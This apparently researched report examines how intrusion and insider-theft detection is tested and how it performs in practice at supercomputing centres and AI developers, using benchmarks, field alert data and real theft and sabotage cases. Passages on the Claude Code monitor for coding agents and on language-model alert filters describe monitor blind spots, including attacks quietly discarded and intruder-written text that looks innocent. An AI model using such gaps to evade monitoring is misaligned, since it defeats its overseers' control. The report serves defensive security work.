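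The mix of attacks was unrealistic too. The 1998 data contained 114 attempts to gain administrator rights and only 64 scans, though scans were by far the most common attack reported at the time. An average detection rate over all the attacks is therefore a poor measure of performance in the field. Most attacks also targeted a handful of machines. A group could have reduced its false alarms by watching only those machines, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing so.

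His critique shows that the evaluators had not validated their results, not that the results were wrong. He still considered the work a basis for rough comparisons and the only large-scale attempt at an objective evaluation. The gap between old and new attacks is probably more trustworthy than the false alarm counts, because both kinds of attack had the same background traffic.

### Insiders and simulated staff

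The 1999 evaluation included a small test of insider detection. In all six thefts on the Solaris machine, a user with permission to read protected files sent them out by ordinary means such as email. One rule-based system detected all six, and another system that examined the file system each night detected five. The security policy specified which files had to stay on the machine, so the designers knew what to guard. An AI developer can specify weight files in the same way, but this is harder to do for research ideas.

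The number of false alarms in an insider test depends on how the other staff behave, and here programs simulated the staff. Lippmann and colleagues gave each type of user a statistical profile that included typical login times, session lengths and command frequencies. Simulated programmers edited and compiled code, sent email and read manual pages. The 1998 data also contained some labelled departures from individual users' habits.

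A fixed profile leaves out much of what makes real staff hard to monitor. People change teams, work through the night before a deadline, take over a sick colleague's work or copy an entire folder because an experiment has failed. Suppose each of 1,000 employees has one such day a month. A detector that flags every unusual day will then raise 12,000 harmless alerts a year, and there may be no theft to detect. The same detector could look excellent in a simulation that leaves out those days.

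The simulated thief is also a poor model of a real one. A script sets when the theft happens and which files are taken, whereas a real insider can prepare over months, under cover of a project that gives them a good reason to open the files. Tests on synthetic staff can show whether a detector catches a particular kind of theft, but they are weak evidence about how often it would flag an innocent employee.

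### Mistakes that make detectors look better

Later detectors relied much more on machine learning, which created new ways to overestimate performance. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, looked for ten common mistakes in 30 papers from leading security conferences. Every paper had at least three. The most common mistake, sampling bias (using data that do not represent the real problem), was at least partly present in 90% of the papers.

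Data snooping was next, at 73%. It occurs when designers build a detector with information they would not have in practice. They might use the test data to choose which measurements to include, remove outliers using statistics from the whole dataset, or ignore the order of events. For example, a team might randomly assign days from two months of cluster logs to training and testing. A detector trained on Monday and Wednesday could then score well on Tuesday because its training data already covers that week's project, whereas in use it would have to judge next week's jobs from last week's.

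A related mistake is to choose the alert threshold that gives the best result on the test data. Arp and colleagues warn that a team may not be able to reproduce that setting on a real network, where traffic is more varied. They recommend choosing the threshold on a separate dataset. More than half of the papers at least partly used unsuitable performance measures. The base-rate fallacy that Axelsson had warned about appeared fully in only 10%.

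An experiment with Android apps shows the effect of sampling bias on a malware detector. Arp and colleagues trained the detector, DREBIN, on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores. It detected 96% of the malware. When all the apps came from Google's store, the detection rate fell to 85%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless. The web address of Google's store was one of the five features DREBIN relied on most to recognise harmless apps, so it had partly learned where apps came from.

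Staged attacks on a cluster could cause the same problem. If the security team always launches them from its own test account, a detector may learn to recognise the account. It would then score well in every exercise but miss a thief using a researcher's password.

The survey has limits. Arp and colleagues chose the 30 papers as representative examples, and only four were about network intrusion detection. Their reviewers usually agreed with each other, but the authors who answered a questionnaire, covering 13 of the papers, agreed with the findings about specific mistakes only 63% of the time on average. Still, all of these authors accepted that their own paper might have at least one of the mistakes, and 92% said that researchers often test detectors only in the laboratory.

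### Graphs of system activity

Many recent research detectors work on provenance graphs, which show how information moves through a computer. Each process, file or network connection is a node, and each interaction between two of them is an edge. If a program reads a password file and then contacts an unfamiliar server, the graph links the program to both the file and the server. The detector learns the normal pattern of these links and reports the nodes that do not fit.

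Published detection rates for such systems are often close to perfect. Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that this is partly due to generous scoring. Some researchers labelled every node within two steps of a real attack node as malicious. Others labelled everything descended from a compromised process as malicious, or gave one score to a whole batch of events. Detectors then received credit for flagging harmless activity near the attack. Most of the leading systems produced alerts containing tens of thousands of nodes or events, and an analyst would have to search through them to find the few that mattered.

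Bilot and Pasquier's team went through the DARPA datasets by hand and found between 41 and 123 malicious nodes in each, where earlier researchers had labelled thousands as malicious. In the test portion of one dataset, E3-CADETS, 68 of 268,153 nodes are malicious, about one in 3,900. A detector that flagged every malicious node and just 0.1% of the harmless ones would flag 268 harmless nodes, so only about a fifth of the nodes it flagged would be malicious.

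The team built a detector called Orthrus to produce shorter reports. It compares what each process does with what a neural network predicts from the surrounding graph, then groups the nodes that differ most from the predictions and traces how they are connected. It found at least one node from every attack in six datasets and raised fewer false positives than the five earlier systems it was compared with. Bilot and Pasquier argue that finding at least one node from each attack with few false positives is a better goal than finding every malicious node, since one good alert is enough to start an investigation.

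In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) then compared eight published detectors. They rebuilt them in a single framework, tuned them in the same way and tested them on nine DARPA datasets that simulate long, stealthy intrusions. The experiments took more than 453 days of computing time. They found that some systems had learned from test data, and that the same system with the same settings could perform very differently from one run to the next. Earlier researchers had usually tuned their own detector carefully but not the ones they compared it with.

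The team also tried a much simpler detector, Velox, which scores each interaction separately and ignores the wider graph. A small neural network predicts the type of interaction from the text that describes the two nodes, such as a file path, a command line or a network address. A poor prediction produces a high anomaly score. Only Velox and Orthrus found all three attacks in E3-CADETS with high precision, and Velox needed far less time and memory. Bilot and Pasquier report equivalent results on the other datasets.

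Attack detection precision (ADP), the measure used to compare the systems, runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when a detector finds every attack without false alarms. It summarises performance over all possible thresholds, so a security team can't use a near-perfect ADP to predict how many alerts it will get each day. The number of attacks is also small. E3-CADETS has three, and a detector that catches only 37% of intrusions would still catch all of them about one time in twenty.

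The same group built the two best detectors, decided which nodes counted as malicious and introduced ADP, so an independent repeat would be valuable. This is less of a concern for the Velox result, because it undermines the case for the group's own more complicated system.

Velox may have done well because the older detectors were needlessly complex, or because the attacks were too easy to find. Bilot and Pasquier did not expect text descriptions alone to work so well, and they ask whether the datasets are realistic. They cite research showing that synthetic background activity makes harmless events too easy to dismiss, and that conspicuous attacks are too easy to catch. McHugh had raised the problem with background activity 25 years earlier. Until researchers repeat the comparison on messier data, its results are better evidence against the old benchmarks than for using Velox on a research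 cluster.

### Testing a language model that filters alerts

A security team can also use a language model to read alerts and discard the ones that look harmless, as Anthropic did in early 2026 with the alerts from its Claude Code monitor.

A fair test of such a filter measures both the share of false alarms it removes and the share of real attacks it removes with them. The first share is easier to measure because every team has plenty of false alarms. Suppose a filter discards 99% of the false alarms and 10% of the real attacks. Anthropic's 10,000 weekly positives would shrink to about 100, and the whole system's detection rate would fall from the monitor's 91% to 82%. Analysts would notice the smaller workload immediately, but they would not notice the lower detection rate until an attack got through.

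Anthropic could have measured this loss without creating new attacks by running the second model on the roughly 170 artificial attack transcripts that the monitor had already flagged. If the second model had kept all of them, Anthropic could have been fairly confident that the model discards fewer than 2% of similar attacks.

Public datasets are a poor choice for testing language models. Arp and colleagues warn that even ordinary detectors can benefit from researchers' prior knowledge of a well-known dataset, and they recommend adding more recent data. The problem is probably worse for a language model, which may have been trained on papers describing the DARPA attacks, so a high score could partly reflect memorization. The test should also include alerts with text that an intruder wrote to look innocent, because file names and commands in a real alert may come from the intruder.

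### From a good score to a changing cluster

Tests with known attacks are good at exposing failures. If a detector misses a staged theft on a quiet test network, it will probably miss the same theft on a busy cluster. These tests can also show which log contains traces of an attack, as the Solaris results did, and which of two detectors does better on the same data. A high score is less likely than a failure to carry over to another environment, especially if the alert threshold depends on what was normal during the test.

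Orthrus sets its threshold at the highest anomaly score in a sample of ordinary activity. That works if the sample contains nearly every kind of harmless work. On a research cluster, a new experiment may use programs, file names and access patterns that were not in the sample. Velox could have the same problem because it depends on the names of files and commands, and researchers constantly create new ones.

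Small changes in normal activity can greatly increase the number of false alerts, even when the detector and its threshold stay the same. The illustrative cluster produces about 100 false alerts a day at a threshold of 4.26. If a new project raises the average score of harmless events by half a standard deviation, the number rises to about 850. If the average rises by a full standard deviation, the number reaches about 5,600, while ten analysts can investigate only 160 alerts a day. A benchmark with steady background traffic would not have revealed this problem.

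A developer can estimate how many false alerts a detector raises by running it on the developer's own logs, without staging any attacks. The developer trains the detector on the first few weeks of logs, sets the threshold, and counts the alerts in the following week, then shifts both periods forward by a week and repeats. The worst week matters more than the average, because a flood of false alerts can hide a real intrusion. The team should investigate a sample of the alerts in case one of them is real.

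Measuring the detection rate takes more work. To rule out a rate below 90% with reasonable confidence, a team would have to stage 29 different intrusions, and the detector would have to catch every one. Lippmann and colleagues needed between a week and a month to develop and automate each attack for the 1998 evaluation. At that pace, 29 attacks would take one person between seven months and nearly two and a half years, and the cluster's jobs would be very different by then.

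## Measurements and interviews from working security teams

Live systems contain real attacks and real harmless activity, but nobody has a complete list of which events are malicious. Researchers who study working security teams therefore start with the intrusions a team eventually found and look back at how the alarms responded. For research computing, the fullest public record comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. NCSA's users run their own code in large jobs, much as researchers do on a training cluster, but parts of its network accept connections from anywhere in the world, which an AI developer would be unlikely to allow.

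### Two decades of break-ins at a supercomputing centre

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen et al., 2024) studied the forensic reports on 227 successful attacks on NCSA between 2002 and 2022. An attack counted as successful if it seriously disrupted a system or left evidence of a compromise or a data leak. Only 78% of the reports identified how the attacker got in, and only 54% gave the time the attack started.

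Attackers most often got in using stolen credentials for valid accounts, followed by malware and software exploits. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (PSC) also attributes the great majority of its incidents to compromised accounts, but gives no count.

Successful attacks on NCSA fell from about 13 a year until early 2018 to 11 in total over the next four years. In 2010 and 2011, NCSA had improved its logging and monitoring, hired more security staff and introduced two-factor authentication. Staff credit the two-factor authentication and extra monitoring for having fewer emergencies. Yang and colleagues are more cautious, because attackers' habits may also have changed. Even if the upgrade did cause the fall, it's impossible to tell from the data how much came from better detection and how much from better logins.

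The security team discovered 66% of attacks on the day they began. This figure can include only attacks whose start the team could date, which were probably easier to trace. Investigating an attack took much longer than detecting it. For the 28 attacks after 2016 with usable dates, the investigation took 53 days on average and 253 at most.

Attacks were most often discovered between 8 and 10 a.m. and on Mondays, although more started outside working hours than during them. In a November 2021 break-in, the first alert came two minutes after the intruder got in, but an analyst didn't recognise the attack until nearly three and a half hours later, at 7:11 a.m. An extra person on the night shift might have saved hours, while a better detector would have saved at most two minutes.

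*Security Testbed for Preempting Attacks against Supercomputing Infrastructure* (Cao, Kalbarczyk and Iyer, 2024) examined which alerts came before the damage in more than 200 NCSA incidents, presumably mostly the same ones. It identified 19 kinds of critical alert, such as an account gaining administrator rights without authorisation. These alerts are near-certain signs of an intrusion, but they always appeared too late to prevent the damage. The incidents produced only 98 of them in total, so more than half of the attacks raised none.

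Earlier warning has to come from combining alerts that mean little individually. Cao and colleagues found that a detector is most useful when an attack has produced a sequence of two to four alerts. An attack that produces only one alert tends to succeed immediately, and by the fifth alert the damage has usually happened. On NCSA's testbed, a detector that combines alerts in this way flagged a family of ransomware before staff noticed it. Cao and colleagues concede that this approach can't stop a malicious insider who does all the damage in a single step.

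They also argue that detectors can rely on old patterns because attackers repeat themselves, but their evidence for this is mixed. One sequence, in which an intruder downloads code, installs it deep in the operating system and erases the traces, appeared in 137 incidents, about 60% of the total. Elsewhere in the same paper they give a count of 14 for the most frequent sequence, so the two figures presumably use different definitions. They also treat the finding that more than 95% of attacks have "up to 33%" of their alerts in common as a sign of high similarity, but 33% is an upper limit, so the finding could equally mean that most attacks have little in common.

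### What set off the alerts

NCSA's nine-person security team monitors its network with Zeek, an open-source program, and a set of custom rules. Yang and colleagues obtained 115.6 million of the resulting alerts from 2018 to 2022. They sorted the 14.4 million from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27% |
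| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The 0.01% figure is inflated by one noisy intruder, who caused 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts tied to the period's three successful attacks. The other two attacks together produced 13, or about one alert in 1.1 million. On the day of the quieter of these two, when someone mined cryptocurrency from an internal account, the team received 24,921 alerts, and only one was about the mining.

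Nearly all the failed attempts were scans, in which someone tries many addresses to see which ones respond. Cao and colleagues also found that repeated scans made up about 80,000 of the 94,000 daily alerts in a sample month.

The largest group of benign triggers, 2.7 million alerts, came from outside firms that NCSA had engaged to test its security. Most came in early 2022, when the firms were checking for a newly discovered flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. Websites that NCSA hosted for partner organisations triggered another 1.4 million, because an unfamiliar domain on an internal machine can also be a sign of a break-in.

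A further 2.6 million benign triggers were mostly reports that Zeek's own logging had failed. Calling these benign seems too lenient, because a gap in the logs is harmless only if nothing happened during it. For two of the successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, the relevant alert records are missing.

Two NCSA analysts helped the researchers work through each category of alert. They counted an alert as benign only when they had clear evidence, so the benign share of 49% is a minimum. The quarter of alerts labeled unknown could contain more benign triggers, more failed attempts or attacks that the team missed. Even the team's own activity was hard to identify. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a team member had set up to test the blocking system.

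Zeek's alerts revealed seven (64%) of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Account owners reported two of the others, and other people or tools found the remaining two. With so few attacks, the uncertainty range for the 64% is wide, from about 31% to 89%, and the figure excludes attacks that nobody found. The network alerts worked best when an intruder went on to scan or attack other machines. They failed when the intruder stole a small amount of data, such as credentials or meeting notes, or sent only a few phishing emails. The study didn't include NCSA's host-based alerts, so the whole defence may detect a larger share of attacks.

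Yang and colleagues also scored each machine by how rare its combination of alerts was that day. All three machines with successful attacks in the later period stood out. This is encouraging for teams that can investigate only the top of a ranked list, but three attacks are too few to estimate a detection rate.

There seem to be no comparable public counts from NERSC, the main computing centre of the US Department of Energy's Office of Science, or for intrusion alerts at AI developers. The nearest figure from an AI developer is the 10,000 positives a week from Anthropic's Claude Code monitor, which covers coding agents rather than intruders.

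### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) measures detection delay across many industries, based on the targeted attacks that consultants at Mandiant, an incident response business within Google Cloud, investigated in 2025. The median delay was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies on behalf of the North Korean state. An AI developer has reason to worry about both.

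Victims found the first evidence of the intrusion themselves in 52% of the investigations, up from 43% in 2024. An outside organisation told the victim in 34% of cases, and the attacker did so in the other 14%. The attackers' share is higher in ransomware cases, at 44%, because extortion requires the victim to know about the attack.

Neither figure describes intrusions in general, because Mandiant's customers' case files are not a random sample. The median may be too long because a company that catches an intruder within an hour may never need to hire Mandiant. The files also omit intrusions that nobody discovers, which pulls the median down. The mix of cases changes from year to year, and Mandiant attributes most of the latest rise to espionage and North Korean workers. Mandiant also sells incident response and security consulting, so it has a commercial interest in the report's recommendation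 of more monitoring, though the advice may well be right.

At NCSA, the team detected two-thirds of datable attacks on the day they happened. One likely reason for the difference is that many intruders there used the compromised machines for conspicuous attacks on others, which a spy would avoid. *SherAgent* (2026) reports a manual analysis of 596 randomly selected alerts from cloud systems, office computers and managed clients. Most of the attacks were over within four hours, though a few lasted up to a month. For most of them, an alarm the next morning would have come too late. This sample also leaves out intrusions that raised no alert.

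These delays can serve as inputs to the rate-limit formula for model weights. With a 14-day detection delay and a two-day response, outgoing traffic must stay below about 12 Mbit/s to protect a 2 TB model. With a 122-day delay, the limit falls to 1.5 Mbit/s. Because these delays are medians, both limits would fail in the half of cases where detection takes longer, if the thief starts copying on the first day.

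Evidence can also be deleted during a long delay. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, malware that gives attackers a hidden way back into a system, lasted 393 days on average in Mandiant's cases, and many companies delete their logs after 90 days. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's summary of the report (Kutscher, 2026), warns that these companies can't establish how the intruder got in or how much the intruder reached. An AI developer in that position might know that someone had been inside its environment but be unable to tell whether they took the model weights.

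### What analysts mean by a false positive

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports an online survey of 20 security practitioners, followed by interviews with 21 people in seven security operations centres. Five of the centres were in the UK, and five of the seven monitored other companies' networks for a fee. The researchers used existing contacts to reach senior staff, who helped arrange the interviews, so the sample was not random. Most interviews lasted about an hour, and the researchers interviewed several people together at one organisation.

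Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. Respondents' estimates of precision varied widely. One said that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200.

The 99% in the paper's title was one lead analyst's estimate, not a measurement, and Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that it mostly described benign triggers. For example, one interviewee complained about rules that flag outdated versions of Java. The rules are correct every time, but many companies knowingly keep old versions. Actual false positives also occurred. One customer sold drop-leaf tables, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command that deletes a table from a database. The team couldn't switch the rule off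 because the same words could appear in a real attack.

This distinction probably explains an apparent contradiction with earlier interviews. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 people for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* and reported disagreements between analysts and their managers. The participants worried about the volume of unfiltered alerts but didn't consider false positives a major problem. If most unwanted alerts are benign triggers, an analyst can be satisfied with the tool's accuracy and still be unable to get through the queue. In that case, a more accurate detector may not help much, because analysts still wouldn't know whether somebody had authorised the activity. One interviewee's team investigated a flood of strange network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. Nobody had told them about the tool, even though the networking team sat right next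 to them.

Incentives also increase the number of alerts. Analysts at companies that monitor customers' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they tended to report anything suspicious, for fear of looking incompetent or being fined. Customers then receive more alarms and have to decide which to believe. In 2013 a new detection tool at the retailer Target flagged malware designed to steal customers' card data, but the security team in Minneapolis took no action. Staff had also switched off the tool's ability to delete malware automatically.

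Axelsson had to guess how security staff react to false alarms. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) later tested this by asking people to classify simulated alarms as true or false. In one group, 50% of the alarms were false, and in the other, 86% were. The second group was 40% slower and its precision was 47% lower, but the share of true alarms recognised did not differ significantly between the groups.

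The lower precision doesn't have to mean that people became worse at the task. Someone who correctly classifies 80% of both true and false alarms would have a precision of 80% in the first group and 39% in the second. The slower pace is better evidence that false alarms affect people, and it matters in practice because a slower analyst gets through fewer alerts. The experiment couldn't show what happens after months of mostly false alarms.

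### How teams set their alarms

Interviewees described tuning as routine manual work. They learn what is normal for an organisation, set thresholds to match, and periodically review the alarms to remove noise. One team goes through old tickets with its customers to check that they will tolerate the number of alarms. This practice is much closer to the staffing limit than to the cost rule described earlier. Much of the work is rewriting rules rather than moving a threshold, because many security operations centres still rely heavily on rule-based network detection (*Ruling the Unruly*, 2025).

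In 2020 NCSA added a system that automatically blocks outside addresses when they trigger certain alerts. It handled 45% of alerts in the later period, about 11,200 a day. At half an hour per alert, investigating the remaining 13,800 a day would still take about 860 analysts. NCSA has nine people, so it can't have investigated most alerts individually. Automatic blocking also makes mistakes that may go unnoticed. Nearly two-fifths of the alerts it handled had benign causes.

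Suppression lists remove alerts from sources that the team already trusts, such as its own vulnerability scanner. This can save a lot of work, but an intruder who takes over a trusted machine gets the same exemption. NCSA's list includes services that are allowed to move large amounts of data across the network. All the special services on the list accounted for only 260 alerts in 578 days, or less than one every two days. Suppressing them saves little work, and it weakens monitoring of machines that would be ideal for stealing data. An AI developer should be very reluctant to make a similar exception for the servers that handle checkpoints.

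Exceptions also tend to stay in place after the reason for them has gone. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of detection rule repositories, found that they accumulate and persist. Giving every exception an owner and an expiry date would help, as expiry dates on access permissions do.

Combining repeated alerts also shortens the queue. Zeek can summarise a scan of 200 machines in one alert, but the summary leaves out which machines the scanner tried. As a result, Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52% of the later alerts. They recovered many of the missing addresses from NCSA's much larger connection logs, which it keeps for two years. A team can safely show analysts summaries if it keeps the details somewhere searchable.

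In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 47% of respondents said they processed alerts in order of severity. Serious alerts then get a quick response, but the NCSA data suggest that the most serious ones often arrive after the damage is done. Minor alerts can also become urgent quickly. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to a second group, and Mandiant found that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. If a team leaves minor malware alerts for a few hours, the second group may already have access by the time anyone reads them.

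Risk-based alerting tries to fix this by adding up the scores of several minor alerts about the same user or machine and notifying an analyst when the total is high enough. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) tests the idea on alerts from one company's computers. Only the researchers can access the data, so outside groups can't repeat the test.

A team can also set one threshold for paging an analyst and a lower one for logging. On the illustrative cluster, it could page someone above 4.26, which produces about 100 false alerts a day, and only log events above 3.09, which produces about 10,000. The lower threshold catches 90% of malicious events, but nobody reads most of those records unless another clue leads to them. The intruder who broke into NCSA in November 2021 had triggered five scanning alerts about a month earlier. Each was too weak to act on,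 and they became useful only when investigators searched the old logs.

Reviewing closed alerts is the only one of these practices that can reveal a wrong dismissal. It takes analysts' time instead of saving it, and analysts who review alerts only to reduce noise may not look for missed attacks. Analysts also have to record why they closed an alert. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) lists defects in security reports, drawn from published guidance and interviews with practitioners. One is declaring an alert false because the traffic was "confirmed to be used for business purposes", without saying who confirmed it or what the business purpose was. A second analyst would have to repeat the investigation to check that decision.

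### Language models that close alerts

A language model could read far more of the alert queue than nine people can. The evidence on whether it closes the right alerts comes mainly from simulations and benchmarks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated two days of activity that included legitimate but unexpected events, such as a reorganisation and the launch of a new service. A model then decided which alerts an analyst should see.

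The model closed about 90% of the false alerts, reducing them from roughly 33 a day to three. It also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence included part of an attack. Of the 39 attacks that the detectors had caught, 12 to 17 no longer appeared in the analysts' queue at all, so the share of attacks caught by the whole system fell from 53% to between 30% and 37%.

In this small simulation, 57% of the alerts given to the model were real, compared with about one in 13,000 at NCSA. The exact figures therefore won't carry over to a working team, but a filter could still discard attacks without anyone noticing. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) also studies triage by language models, but on a benchmark rather than in a working team.

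SherAgent uses a language model to trace how an attack unfolded, starting from real alerts that merit action. It therefore doesn't test how often a model would wrongly dismiss such an alert. The clearest public example of live use is the filter behind Anthropic's Claude Code monitor, which was untested as of February 2026. No public field study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have checked a random sample of the alerts that a model dismissed.

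### Estimating what everyone missed

All these field figures leave out intrusions that nobody found. NCSA's 227 attacks are the ones its team learned about, and Mandiant's median detection delay covers only intrusions that were eventually discovered. A team that finds fewer intrusions each year might have better defences, or it might be missing more.

A random sample of closed alerts can miss many attacks unless it is very large. A team that reviews 300 and finds no attacks can be reasonably confident that fewer than 1% of its closed alerts are attacks, but 1% of NCSA's 13,800 daily alerts would still be 138 a day. To rule out a rate of one in a million, the team would have to review about three million alerts. It would do better to concentrate on rare combinations of alerts and on alerts about its most valuable systems, though the results would not describe all closed alerts. Neither method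 would find intrusions that never raised an alert.

Planted test attacks can fill part of this gap, because the team that plants them knows the right answer. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes injecting synthetic attacks to measure how well a security operations centre performs. The people on duty shouldn't know when a test is coming, but somebody else must keep a record of it, or it may be forgotten as NCSA's scanner was.

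Suppose testers carry out 20 harmless imitation thefts over a year. The detectors raise alerts for 18, a language model closes three of those alerts, and an analyst dismisses one more. The team has caught 14 of the 20, or 70%, and knows that the language model missed more attacks (three) than the detectors did (two). If the testers had instead inserted fake alerts into the queue, they would have measured triage but not the detectors' misses.

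If the team also found seven real intrusions that year, a detection rate of 70% would suggest that there were about ten and the team missed three. With only 20 tests, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%, which puts the total between about eight and 15. The estimate also assumes real intruders are as easy to catch as the testers. Testers usually use known methods and have limited time, while a spy may wait for months or use a method nobody has thought to test.

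## Reported thefts, sabotage and break-ins at AI and research computing sites

Reports of real intrusions sometimes show things that a staged attack can't, such as what a suspected employee will tell an investigator or how long an old password will go on working. All six cases here involved human intruders, three of them insiders. The evidence ranges from jury verdicts to a company's brief statement about itself, and several of the dates that matter most for detection are not public.

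### The theft of Google's AI trade secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and the programs that join thousands of them into one machine for training large models. Most of what is known about how Google caught him comes from the prosecutors' account in the first indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024). The jury did not have to rule on every detail about Google's security to convict him.

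According to the indictment, Google had most of the usual security layers. Employees logged in with two-factor authentication on devices that Google recognised, and only people whose work required the sensitive files could open them. A data loss prevention system, which detects confidential material leaving a network, monitored and logged certain transfers. Automated tools and analysts also searched a database of badge scans and login addresses for contradictions, such as an employee's badge opening a door in one place while their account logged in from another.

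Ding had permission to read the files. Between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023, he uploaded them at intervals to a personal cloud account. He changed their format first, which prosecutors say helped him avoid immediate detection. The first indictment listed more than 500 files, and the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* puts the number at more than 1,000. In June 2022 a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer, and by May 2023 he had founded a company, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about the offer or the company.

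As far as is known, Google first detected Ding's uploads on or after December 2, 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account. By December 8 an investigator was questioning him. Ding said he had wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Prosecutors do not mention any search of his earlier activity at that point. On December 14 he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on December 26 he resigned.

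Around December 29, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing the month before. It locked his laptop remotely, searched his network history and found the older uploads, from 2022 and 2023. Investigators also found camera footage of another employee scanning Ding's badge at the entrance to his building while Ding was in China. The FBI searched for evidence on January 6, 2024, the day before his flight. The detection delay, from the first upload to the search of his network history, was about 587 days.

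At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, but the jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, leaving the theft convictions in place. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, as Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) notes, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that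 Ding is appealing his conviction.

Judge Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" at the sentencing, but "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If the second description is fair, it is more worrying for a security team, because a feeble effort went unnoticed for a year and a half at a company with far more monitoring than most.

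### Two insiders who damaged training work

In October 2024 a report spread on the Chinese messaging service WeChat that an intern had sabotaged model training at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. According to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024), the company confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with training that summer, but said that rumours of 8,000 affected GPUs and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated. It had dismissed the intern in August.

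UDN's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬* describes an internal ByteDance notice from November. In it, the company claimed that the intern, Tian Keyu, had written and altered code in June and July 2024 to attack his team's training jobs because he was unhappy with how the team shared its resources. ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). Tian repeatedly denied responsibility and said another intern had done it.

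He has since given a different account. In October 2026 he told Bloomberg that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and that he had been wrong to do so, as reported in ITHome's *挑战李飞飞*. The court found that he had broken his contract and ordered him to forfeit his wages and pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of what it had asked for. The breach of contract finding does not settle whether he also altered code, as the company alleged.

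ByteDance has not explained who noticed the interference or what the first sign was. UDN repeats a Chinese press report that training results fluctuated and that a specialist team could not find the cause. If the report is accurate, the first sign was a disappointing experiment, which researchers see all the time. Whether or not it is accurate, the layer that failed was least privilege, since an intern could stop or change work that wasn't his.

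Prosecutors have published a clearer timeline for a case at a smaller company in Beijing. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes an engineer surnamed Wang, who worked on AI-generated short dramas. In July and August 2024 the company told his department three times to move its data to a new cluster, because the company would lose its right to use the old one. Wang acknowledged the message. On the afternoon of September 3 he logged in to the old cluster with his old password, which still worked. He used the highest level of administrator rights to delete the files of another department, which developed AI games, and then went home.

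Maintenance staff noticed a problem and stopped the deletion 17 hours after it began. By then Wang had deleted 89 terabytes, including years of training material and models the company had developed itself. He claimed he had thought the data was no longer needed. Prosecutors argued that he was clearing space to run an acquaintance's model on the company's machines. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and a higher court rejected his appeal.

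Two layers of security failed before detection mattered. The company had withdrawn the department's permission to use the cluster but hadn't closed the department's accounts, and an ordinary engineer could act as an administrator. Seventeen hours after an afternoon login is the following morning, when NCSA's staff also most often discovered attacks.

### Break-ins from outside

On May 11, 2020, the operators of ARCHER, then the UK's national supercomputer, closed it to users after finding that intruders had exploited its login machines. Several German centres closed clusters the same day, and others in Germany and Switzerland followed within a week. EGI, a federation of research computing centres, reported in technical notices that intruders had moved from one site to the next with users' stolen login credentials. Some of them mined cryptocurrency, on some machines only at night, but EGI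 did not know what the others wanted.

The centres had little to stop someone with a valid credential. Researchers often hold accounts at several of them, so a credential stolen at one site could give access to others. The operators responded effectively by shutting off access, and ARCHER's users had to replace their passwords and keys before they could return. The shutdown also locked out every legitimate researcher, which a commercial laboratory in the middle of a training run would be more reluctant to do. The centres published too little to show when the first intrusion happened or to identify the first alert.

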